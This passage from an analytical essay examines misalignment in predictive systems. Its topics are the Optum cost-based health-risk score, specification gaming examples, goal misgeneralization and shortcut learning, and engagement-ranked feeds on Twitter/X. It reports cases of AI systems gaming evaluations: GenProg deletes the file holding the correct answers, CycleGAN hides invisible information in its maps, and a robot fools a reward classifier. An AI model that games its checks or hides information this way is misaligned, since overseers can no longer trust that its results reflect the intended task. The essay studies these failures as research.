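By the test above, this is a bad target. There was no loophole to close, since the model predicted what its label measured, about equally well for both races. Changing the label also reduced the disparity, which is consistent with a bad target. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to switch to a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction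 of 84 per cent.

Predicting cost made some sense, because the programmes aimed partly to save money and an actuarial society's review had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted costs. The doctors who made many of the final decisions corrected little of the error. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the programmes had picked people at random from each score level and 26.9 per cent if they had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level.

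### Learners that exploited the data or the evaluation

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Victoria Krakovna started, is the best-known collection of exploited flaws. One entry describes a 2015 experiment in which neural networks had to tell pictures of edible mushrooms from pictures of poisonous ones. The experimenters alternated the two kinds, and the networks relied on the order without learning anything about the pictures. Shuffling the pictures would have revealed this. A network can only use the order if it carries something over from one picture to the next, so an ordinary image classifier that handles each picture separately couldn't have learned to do this.

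Another entry describes an image classifier that inferred labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive rather than from the images, apparently by timing how long the files took to read. The source is a 2013 comment on an internet forum, so this is an anecdote rather than a documented experiment.

The list also contains two cases from GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by trying changes and keeping those that score well. In one, GenProg changed a faulty sorting program to output an empty list, which passed because the evaluation only checked that the output was in order. In the other, the evaluation compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a file. GenProg's solution deleted the file and output nothing.

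Calling labels "fixed" assumes that the system can't change them. In the GenProg case, the correct answers existed in advance, as they do in supervised learning, but the repaired program was able to delete the file that held them. GenProg's outputs were programs, so they could act on the evaluation directly. A spam filter outputs "spam" or "not spam", and neither deletes anything unless someone connects it to a program that does.

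CycleGAN, an image generator trained without rewards or evolution, had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then turn the maps back into photographs. It hid information in the maps that was invisible to people, and training favoured this because it helped to reproduce the photographs. The loophole existed because the map was the input to the second step, and an image has plenty of room for hidden information, whereas a yes-or-no label has hardly any. This gives some support to the view that generative systems have loopholes that classifiers lack, although it is a single case.

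### What the list of examples can show

A version of *Specification Gaming Examples* whose newest entry dates from 2021 contains 62 cases. They are grouped below by type of system, though a few could fit in more than one group.

| Type of system | Entries | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 30 | Mostly games and robots; one language model |
| Evolutionary search, which varies designs and keeps the best | 25 | Mostly simulated creatures; includes GenProg and both image classifiers |
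| Other | 7 | Mostly game players; one image generator |
| Ordinary classifier or scoring system trained on fixed labels | 0 | |

The list, like any count of incidents, leaves out the systems that worked as intended. It therefore can't show that ordinary classifiers are free of specification gaming, or that reinforcement learning and evolution account for about nine-tenths of the problem.

The count also depends on how cases reach the list. Krakovna combined older collections and invited people to submit more through an online form. According to an online discussion of the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, it received a number of new submissions after a burst of attention. Less visible failures are easily missed. Obermeyer and colleagues had to link the health-risk score to medical records to notice its problem. That case isn't on the list, although a leading journal published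 it in 2019.

Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) included among the list's cases the skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, but the later version of the list omits it. If people now classify similar failures as shortcut learning, the zero in the table also partly reflects that change in definition. The later version predates most of the publicised cases of language models gaming their tests, so it provides little evidence about today's chatbots.

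The entries do show that specification gaming happens in many forms and under two quite different training methods, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. Both methods try things out and keep what scores well, which gives them many chances to find a loophole. In seven of the 62 cases, an agent exploited a predictive model. In one, engineers trained a classifier to recognise images of a finished task and rewarded a robot according to the classifier's confidence. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that produced a confidence of 100 per cent, without pushing the object to where it should have gone. On this evidence, classifiers may matter to specification gaming more as targets for agents to exploit than as systems that exploit loopholes themselves.

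### Whether a bad target is built in

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that, in at least one large class of systems, even careful developers mostly can't avoid bad targets. They call this class "predictive optimization", and it covers much the same systems as Narayanan and Kapoor's narrow sense of "predictive AI", but only where machine learning makes the forecasts. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues compiled 47 likely examples from a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, then examined eight consequential ones for seven recurring flaws.

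The flaw closest to specification gaming is called target-construct mismatch. The construct is what a decision-maker wants to know about a person, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime if released. Usually nobody can observe it directly, so developers train the model to predict something that has been recorded, such as arrests, which becomes the target. Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A model can therefore predict arrests very accurately without predicting crime equally well, and more data of the same kind won't close the gap.

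Wang and colleagues give the construct and the target for each of their eight systems. One of these systems is the health-risk score, which they identify as Optum's ImpactPro.

| System | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, used in American courts | Risk posed by a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is being mistreated | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals within two years |
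| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether someone judged the person to be at high risk |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health-care costs |
| Upstart, used for loans | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Velogica, used for life insurance | Risk to the insurer | Death, or the lapse of the policy |

The size of the mismatch varies a good deal. A life insurer cares about when people die, and deaths are well recorded, so Velogica's target seems close to what its users want. A lender similarly cares about repayment. Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of mismatch for three of the eight systems (COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and ImpactPro) and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other five. Their argument that there will always be a mismatch "to an extent" is convincing, but it doesn't show that the mismatch is always large enough to matter.

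The argument also applies to only part of predictive AI. It doesn't cover spam filters, because people can look at an email and label what they want to detect, or software that grades essays by copying human graders, because it predicts no future event. The mismatch comes from trying to predict something that people can't observe or record directly, and it can arise whether a system produces a score or a paragraph of text. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), co-written by all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, says that its framework applies whether the predictions come from classical machine learning or generative AI.

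Even a model trained on a perfect target can lead to bad decisions. Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. The pattern was real because hospitals were more likely to put those patients in intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home sooner would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

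A system with an imperfect target may still improve on what people did before. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which using data to advise students raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also note that pretrial detention fell by 67 per cent after New Jersey adopted a risk score, though wider legal reforms make it hard to tell how much the score contributed. Wang and colleagues would put the burden of proving this kind of benefit on developers, and a randomised trial is a good way to meet it.

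*Against Predictive Optimization* treats gaming by people as a separate flaw, under Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". COMPAS, for example, uses defendants' answers to questions such as whether some people must be treated roughly to send them a message, and a defendant can easily guess which answer looks better. Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement. Planners in the United States once considered allocating kidneys by how many years of life a transplant would add. They rejected the idea partly because it would have favored patients whose kidneys failed when they were younger, giving patients a reason to neglect their health. In all of these cases it is people, not the system, who exploit the specification, though the system may become useless as a result.

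### Designers' mistakes and misalignment

A sceptic could say that a bad target is the designer's mistake and doesn't make the system misaligned. The health-risk software predicted costs because its developers asked for costs. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) use the word "misalignment" for a gap between what people intend to predict and what a model predicts. But they treat this gap as a question of validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, and they keep it separate from whether a system complies with people's values.

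The sceptic's reply would also rule out the boat as an example of misalignment. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to mistakes in specifying the task, rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm. The boat went in circles because its designers had rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. Using green blocks as a stand-in for progress is much the same mistake as using cost as a stand-in for illness. Excluding designers' mistakes from misalignment would exclude most of the standard examples of misaligned agents. If such mistakes are included, the health-risk score qualifies, because it reliably and competently produced a result that its users didn't intend.

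Still, the two mistakes have different consequences as the learner improves. Suppose a model is trained with squared error, a common penalty. However clever the training algorithm, the best it can do with cost as the label is to give each patient the average cost of patients with the same recorded details:

f*(x) = E[C | x]

The gap between this prediction and the patient's need comes from the data, so better training can bring the model closer to f*(x) but can't close the gap. Anyone with the right medical records can measure the gap before using the software. Obermeyer and colleagues measured it after the software was already in use. Measuring the gap is much harder for crime, because nobody has a full record of who committed offences without being caught.

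An agent's mistakes have no such limit, because a better agent can reach situations that a worse one never would. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may turn a slight misspecification into an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would have stayed closer to what the designer wanted. The designer may see nothing wrong with the reward until an agent finds the loophole.

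This is a reason to regard bad targets in scoring systems as a milder form of misalignment than loophole-seeking in agents, but it depends on what the learner can influence, not just on whether the system outputs a score or text. If a hospital replaced its risk score with a language model that wrote patient assessments, and trained that model to match past costs, the hospital would probably underserve Black patients in the same way.

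## Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning

A system can learn to pursue the wrong thing even when its designers choose a good target and leave no loophole in the scoring. Training examples usually fit more than one rule, and the system may learn one that agrees with the intended rule throughout training but not afterwards. Researchers call this shortcut learning in classifiers and goal misgeneralization in agents. If these are the same failure, predictive systems already have a problem that people mostly discuss as a danger of advanced agents.

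In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers changed the layout. It had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shapes instead of the shapes themselves. The training labels were all correct, but position predicted them as well as shape did.

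### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, start from this kind of ambiguity. Two versions of a model can score equally well on the training data and behave differently on new data. Which version training produces depends partly on chance and partly on the learner's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of rule it picks up most readily. For the result to count as goal misgeneralization, three things must be true in the new setting:

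1. The model is capable of the intended task.
2. It doesn't do the intended task.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, one that also fitted its behaviour in training.

On this definition, a model is capable of a task if people could get it to do the task well with a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of extra training. The tuning has to be quick compared with teaching the task from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this part of the definition provisional. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can describe the model as doing the corresponding task well without any tuning. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to achieve it.

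For their examples, they also required the other goal to be a non-trivial task that the model does almost perfectly. Some such requirement is necessary because even a model's gibberish is consistent with the goal of producing exactly that gibberish.

One of their examples is a hypothetical ranking system that learns to choose flights for Alice. It gives weights to the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, then picks the flight with the highest total. In the training examples, Alice picks non-stop night flights over flights with one stop because she hates changing planes, although she also dislikes high prices and night flights. Weights of −1, −5 and −3 describe her tastes correctly, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict the same choices because the penalty for a stop outweighs everything else. If several flights are non-stop, a system with the second set of weights will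 prefer an expensive one at night. Changing two weights would correct it, so it is easily capable of the intended task. A customer would call this system predictive, and it satisfies all three conditions.

Alice's choices were accurate feedback, but there were too few to rule out the wrong weights. Goal misgeneralization differs in this way from a badly chosen target, where the feedback itself is wrong.

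Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider only reinforcement learning and require the agent's behaviour to be goal-directed. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations an agent meets and actions it takes. One explanation is that the agent is trying to collect some reward R. The other is that it is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule for acting:

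p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over possible devices

Here η is the plausibility of each reward or device before anyone has seen the agent act. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent collects little of the intended reward in the new setting and p_agent(τ) is higher than p_device(τ) on average.

Langosco and colleagues calculated both sums for a small grid. An agent that still walked to the goal square's old location after the square moved had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised a route, and got lost when its starting square moved, had a probability of about 7 per cent. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments. Their evidence from video games relies on watching what the agents do.

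The best-known of these games is CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Success rates can be misleading because an agent may hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

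Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization excludes classifiers and any language model trained without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues' definition covers any system that learns, but excludes agents that pursue the wrong goal and couldn't have achieved the right one.

### Classifiers that relied on the wrong cue

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues interpret four published image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization, but the evidence that the classifiers meet the three conditions is uneven.

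| Intended task | Cue | Capable of the intended task? | Failed at it in a new setting? | Consistent with another goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell wolves from huskies | Snow | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, detecting snow |
| Detect pneumonia | Hospital | Plausible but untested | Yes | Partly |
| Detect skin tumours | Rulers | Plausible but untested | Partly | Unclear |
| Detect criminals | Smiles | Very doubtful | Not shown | Suspected |

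The wolf classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* is the clearest case of shortcut learning, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to test whether people could spot the fault. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier at first, and only 3 still did after seeing which parts of the pictures it relied on.

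This classifier probably could not have learned to tell the animals apart with a little tuning. It was a logistic regression that used the output of an early layer of a larger image network, and early layers mostly pick up simple features such as edges and colours. The comparison with learning from scratch also means little, because the model needed only 20 pictures for training.

The same paper also reports an unplanned failure, in a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0 per cent on posts it hadn't seen, but only 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would score 50. The posts contained clues such as author names and message headers, which were no help on the web pages. A version trained without many of these clues scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages.

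*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to study how well pneumonia classifiers transfer between hospitals. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and it combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. "Detect the hospital" is an awkward description of its goal on those scans, because none of the hospitals it was trained on is the right answer, so it's hard to say what task the model is doing almost perfectly.

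The evidence for the other two is weaker. The skin-cancer classifier's use of rulers doesn't mean that it ignored the lesion. Critics of the criminality classifier suggested that the non-criminals in its dataset were smiling and the criminals were frowning, but this suspicion about the data doesn't show that the classifier relied on expressions. A model is also very unlikely to detect criminality from a face, however much it is tuned.

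None of the four meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, because none is an agent acting for reward. Extending the definition to classifiers wouldn't help much. A classifier's trajectory is a single answer, and its answers give no reason to think it is trying to say "wolf" when there is snow rather than following a rule of doing so, because both explanations predict the same answers. Langosco and colleagues also say that capability failures and goal failures are difficult to separate in supervised learning.

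A model doesn't always learn to rely on a misleading cue in its training data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, built five training sets in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as liquid with a woman's voice. In four of the five cases, the classifier did significantly worse on recordings without the second sound. For liquid, average recall (the share of each class that the classifier gets right) fell from 0.847 to 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the classifier trained to recognise dogs in recordings that also contained clocks did just as well without the clocks.

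### An agent with a misleading partner

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes an agent trained to cross a simulated 3D landscape and visit coloured spheres in a repeating order. The order changed from game to game, and the agent had to work it out. It gained a point for each correct sphere and lost a point for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess is right one time in twelve. But during training, an expert bot that knew the order was present at least part of the time. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the route and repeat it after the expert had disappeared.

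Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it and losing points, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included its past rewards, so in principle it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. They count this as a capability failure because the agent no longer did anything competently.

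Nobody designed the agent to fail this way, so the case is more informative than CoinRun, where researchers set up the training levels to produce the problem. Shah and colleagues accept that they also constructed many of their examples deliberately. Those examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

The agent's ability to do the intended task is less clear. In the original study, it couldn't solve the task without a partner, and if a partner showed it a wrong route and then disappeared, it kept repeating that route. Another version, trained only in small, flat worlds, did learn to find the order by trial and error, but only after it had learned to follow. This kind of agent therefore seems able to learn the task, but Shah and colleagues don't report how much tuning theirs would have needed to do so. If it would have needed a lot, then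 by their own definition its failure was one of capability, as the wolf classifier's may have been.

### Wrong labels and wrong plans

The wolf classifier and the partner-following agent went wrong for much the same reason. In training, snow reliably indicated the right label, and following the expert reliably led to the right route. The main difference is that the classifier's mistakes don't affect what it sees next. If it mistakes a husky for a wolf, it still gets the same next picture. The agent's first wrong turn leads to a second, and it uses its skill at getting past obstacles to reach the wrong spheres. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent like this can reach arbitrarily bad situations, while a system that has lost its skills can only cause accidents.

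An agent can also cause the distribution shift that makes its learned goal wrong. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simple game earned points for apples and could pick up shields, which destroyed attacking monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games concentrated on shields because monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games learned to switch to apples.

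These are good reasons to expect worse results from agents, but a coherent wrong goal can still be harmless. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples in which a computer asks a person for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given expressions with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was before answering. It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question. Gopher could do the arithmetic, so it fits the definition better than most of the classifiers do. But its error only wasted a little of the user's time, while a classifier that misses pneumonia at a new hospital could do far more harm.

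Models trained without reinforcement learning can also carry out a coherent but wrong plan. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three robot-control models trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Each model takes a camera image and a written instruction, and outputs the movement a demonstrator would have made. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke instead, a task from a different part of their training data.

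The researchers then trained another model on a real robot, using one instruction from one camera position and a second instruction from another. When given the second instruction from the first camera position, the model carried out the first instruction. At each step, it made the same kind of error as the wolf classifier by relying on the background, but its outputs were movements that together competently performed the wrong task. This suggests that wrong labels and wrong plans are the same kind of training failure, and that they differ in severity mostly because of what the outputs are connected to.

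### A direct test of the statistical distinction

Geirhos and colleagues partly blame shortcuts on discriminative learning. A model that only has to separate two classes can use any feature that separates them, sometimes a single pixel, without learning what examples of either class usually look like. A generative model has to account for the whole input. Li and colleagues tested whether this requirement makes generative classifiers less prone to shortcuts.

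Their classifiers use Bayes' rule, as naive Bayes does, and pick the class for which p(x|y) p(y) is highest. For text, a language model supplies p(x|y). For images, the researchers use diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing random noise. To classify a photograph of a bird, they add noise to it and have the model predict that noise twice, once assuming the bird is a waterbird and once assuming it is a landbird. They repeat this with 100 noise samples and choose the class with the smaller average error.

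They used five standard benchmarks, including the celebrity photographs (CelebA) and the tissue images (Camelyon). In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the birds appear against a matching background of water or land. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years, and CivilComments contains online comments, some toxic. In the table, "shifted accuracy" is accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon and accuracy on the group where the model does worst for the others. For FMoW, the images also come from a different period. All figures are percentages.

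| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy, standard training | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Shifted accuracy, standard training | Shifted accuracy, best discriminative method | Shifted accuracy, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
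| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers had the best accuracy under distribution shift on all five benchmarks, beating standard training by between 8 and 47 points. The comparison seems fair, since every classifier learned from scratch and the researchers tuned them all without information about the shift. On CelebA, though, the best discriminative method, which balances the classes in the training data, came within half a point of the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the generative classifier lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy, and its accuracy for the worst-served region in FMoW was still poor, at 35.8 per cent.

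Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to how training corrects errors. A discriminative model can use a shortcut to classify most of the training examples correctly and confidently. Those examples then produce almost no further correction, so training does little to teach the model the intended feature, and the model memorises the exceptions instead. A generative model can always fit an input more closely, so it keeps learning from every example. Measurements on CivilComments fit this explanation, since the corrections from majority examples quickly shrank towards zero in the discriminative model but not in the generative one.

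Model size doesn't seem to explain the results. The generative image models had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million in the smallest discriminative ones, but larger discriminative models did little or no better than smaller ones. On CivilComments, the generative model was smaller than the discriminative one.

### When the advantage reverses

Li and colleagues also studied artificial data in which they controlled how reliable each feature was. The label y is either +1 or −1. Each example has a core feature, a shortcut feature and 1,024 other features that are pure noise:

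core = y + random error with standard deviation σ

shortcut = By with probability 0.9, and −By otherwise

They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an old generative method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. With σ at 0.15, LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression gave it substantial weight until it had thousands of examples. With σ at 0.6, LDA was consistently worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary data and on the minority of examples where the shortcut predicted the wrong class.

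The reversal follows from how LDA sets its weights. When features vary independently within each class, as they do here, each weight is proportional to the distance between the two class averages divided by the feature's variance within a class. For the core feature, this is 2/σ². For the shortcut, the class averages are 0.8B and −0.8B and the variance is 0.36B², which gives 1.6B/0.36B². If B is 1 and there is unlimited data, then

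shortcut weight / core weight = (1.6/0.36) / (2/σ²) ≈ 2.2σ²

The ratio is 0.05 when σ is 0.15 and 0.8 when σ is 0.6. LDA would correctly classify practically all the minority examples at the lower value of σ, but only about 63 per cent of them at the higher value.

LDA therefore favours whichever features are most consistent. This helps when the intended feature is more consistent than the shortcut, but much less when the intended feature is noisy. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists noise in the relevant features as a general cause of shortcut learning.

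The results also depended on the amount of noise in the other features. The discriminative method did better on both ordinary and minority examples when there was little noise, but the generative method did better on both when there was a lot, because logistic regression overfitted to the noise. At intermediate noise levels, the discriminative method was often better on ordinary examples and the generative method on minority examples. Li and colleagues think that CelebA and CivilComments resemble this intermediate case, and they conclude that neither method is better everywhere.

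Li and colleagues say that generative classifiers, especially those based on diffusion, take an impractical amount of computation to run. Their main comparison also leaves out pretraining, which is now very common. In a preliminary test on one benchmark, CelebA, they retrained a discriminative model that had already learned from 1.2 million labelled images. It did better than one trained from scratch but was still less robust than the generative classifier.

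Classifiers that are generative in the statistical sense can be less prone to shortcut learning. But this result concerns systems that return a label and doesn't automatically apply to chatbots.

### Shortcuts in language models

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that language models don't share this advantage when people use them to classify text, even though they are generative in the statistical sense. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict each comment in CivilComments token by token, and then to predict the comment's label. It correctly classified 35.4 per cent of comments in the worst-served group, almost the same as an identical model that learned only to predict the labels (35.7 per cent). The model that learned to predict the comments given their labels got 61.4 per cent right. Learning to generate text didn't help by itself, because the model's last step, from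 the text to the label, was still discriminative. A chatbot does something similar when it reads a comment and then labels it as toxic or non-toxic.

Larger language models have learned shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which BERT had to find the correct line of argument and could beat chance just by detecting the word "not". They report that pretraining like that used for BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had not solved the problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that later language models also rely on unwanted biases in their data. It points out that predicting the next token, like predicting a label, doesn't specify which features the model should use.

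It can be difficult to tell whether a chatbot has misgeneralized or learned what its training rewarded. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen few harmful questions in training, so the rule "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all its examples. But the developers had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness before harmlessness. If those raters preferred informative answers even when the question was harmful, the model had learned what they rewarded, and the problem was a badly chosen training target rather than misgeneralization.

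Simply adding data may not remove shortcuts. The robot-control models that ignored their instructions had learned from a dataset with more than a million episodes. But it combined many separate collections, each with its own scenes, camera positions and tasks, so the background often revealed the task. Xing and colleagues show that, for two equally large collections with no backgrounds or tasks in common, the strength of the link between background and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

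4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of backgrounds and tasks within the two collections, measured in bits. If each collection has only one background and one task, C is 0 and the background reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common backgrounds and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the strength of the link falls to one third. Recording the same scenes ten times as often would make no difference. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, though Langosco and colleagues already knew which feature they needed to vary.

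## Proxy pursuit in recommender systems

The recommender systems that order social media feeds have a problem closer to that of the health-risk score than to goal misgeneralization. They may predict clicks, replies, viewing time and other forms of engagement very accurately, but engagement is only a proxy for what people want to see. For example, a furious reply to a post counts as engagement just as much as a delighted one.

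A feed ranker is a predictive system that generates no content, but its rankings take effect without anyone approving them. If such a system can reliably produce results its users don't want, misalignment doesn't depend on generating content.

### From predictions to a ranking

Rankers usually combine their predictions in a weighted sum and sort posts by the result. For a user u and a post i,

score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + w_K · p_K(u, i)

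Each p is the predicted probability that the user will respond in a particular way, such as by liking the post, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching a video, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's ranker reportedly predicted how long someone would watch, in which case p is an expected time instead of a probability.

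The weights can matter as much as the predictions. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 2 per cent chance each of liking and replying to an insult aimed at their political party. If likes and replies count equally, the photograph ranks higher, with a score of 0.105 to 0.04. If replies count 27 times as much, the insult ranks higher, with a score of 0.56 to 0.235, even though the predictions are the same and could all be correct.

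Engagement ranking relies on people's revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they want. These can differ from their stated preferences, which are what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The researchers excluded people who showed no such gap, so the interviews can't show how common it is. Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what people value, since people may give answers that sound respectable.

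### Audits of Twitter and X

Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however a platform ranks them. To separate the ranker's influence from the user's own choices, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order.

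The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers about chronological tweets were spread.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

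The engagement-based feed also contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 standard deviations), and its tweets left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). But readers felt slightly happier as well as angrier, and they slightly preferred the feed's tweets overall. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable proxy for what people want to see in general, but a poor one when the tweets are political.

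The comparison has some weaknesses. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time in a survey instead of scrolling past them. The ranker also has some influence on the chronological feed, because people often find accounts to follow through their ranked feeds.

Epstein and colleagues compared people's feeds with their values instead of asking them about each post. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and asked how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model identified which of these values each post expressed. The researchers measured agreement between users' values and their feeds by rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones.

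Posts from the accounts people followed agreed moderately with their values, with an average correlation of 0.302. For the posts that X's ranker was more likely to promote from those same accounts, the correlation was −0.150, so the ranker tended to promote the posts that suited people less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). A replication found a similar mismatch for Democrats but a slight positive correlation for Republicans, so X's ranker may not be misaligned with all users.

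Replies are a plausible cause. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but they would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total if each counted 27 times as much as any other action. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the ranker learns to show them more such posts, and they argue again. They haven't tested this loop causally, and their data on personal engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people.

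Ranking by engagement and ranking by values can put posts in almost unrelated orders. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built controls that let people choose how much weight their feed gives to each of 19 values. The average correlation between the resulting order and the engagement-based order was 0.06, although it ranged from −0.57 to 0.67 across feeds.

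Some audits use automated accounts instead of people. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained accounts on Democratic or Republican content in 323 experiments and collected more than 280,000 recommendations. They found that the partisan content TikTok showed differed systematically between the two kinds of account. This method can measure what a ranker recommends, but not whether the recommendations match what a user wants, because automated accounts have no values of their own.

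### Experiments on live feeds

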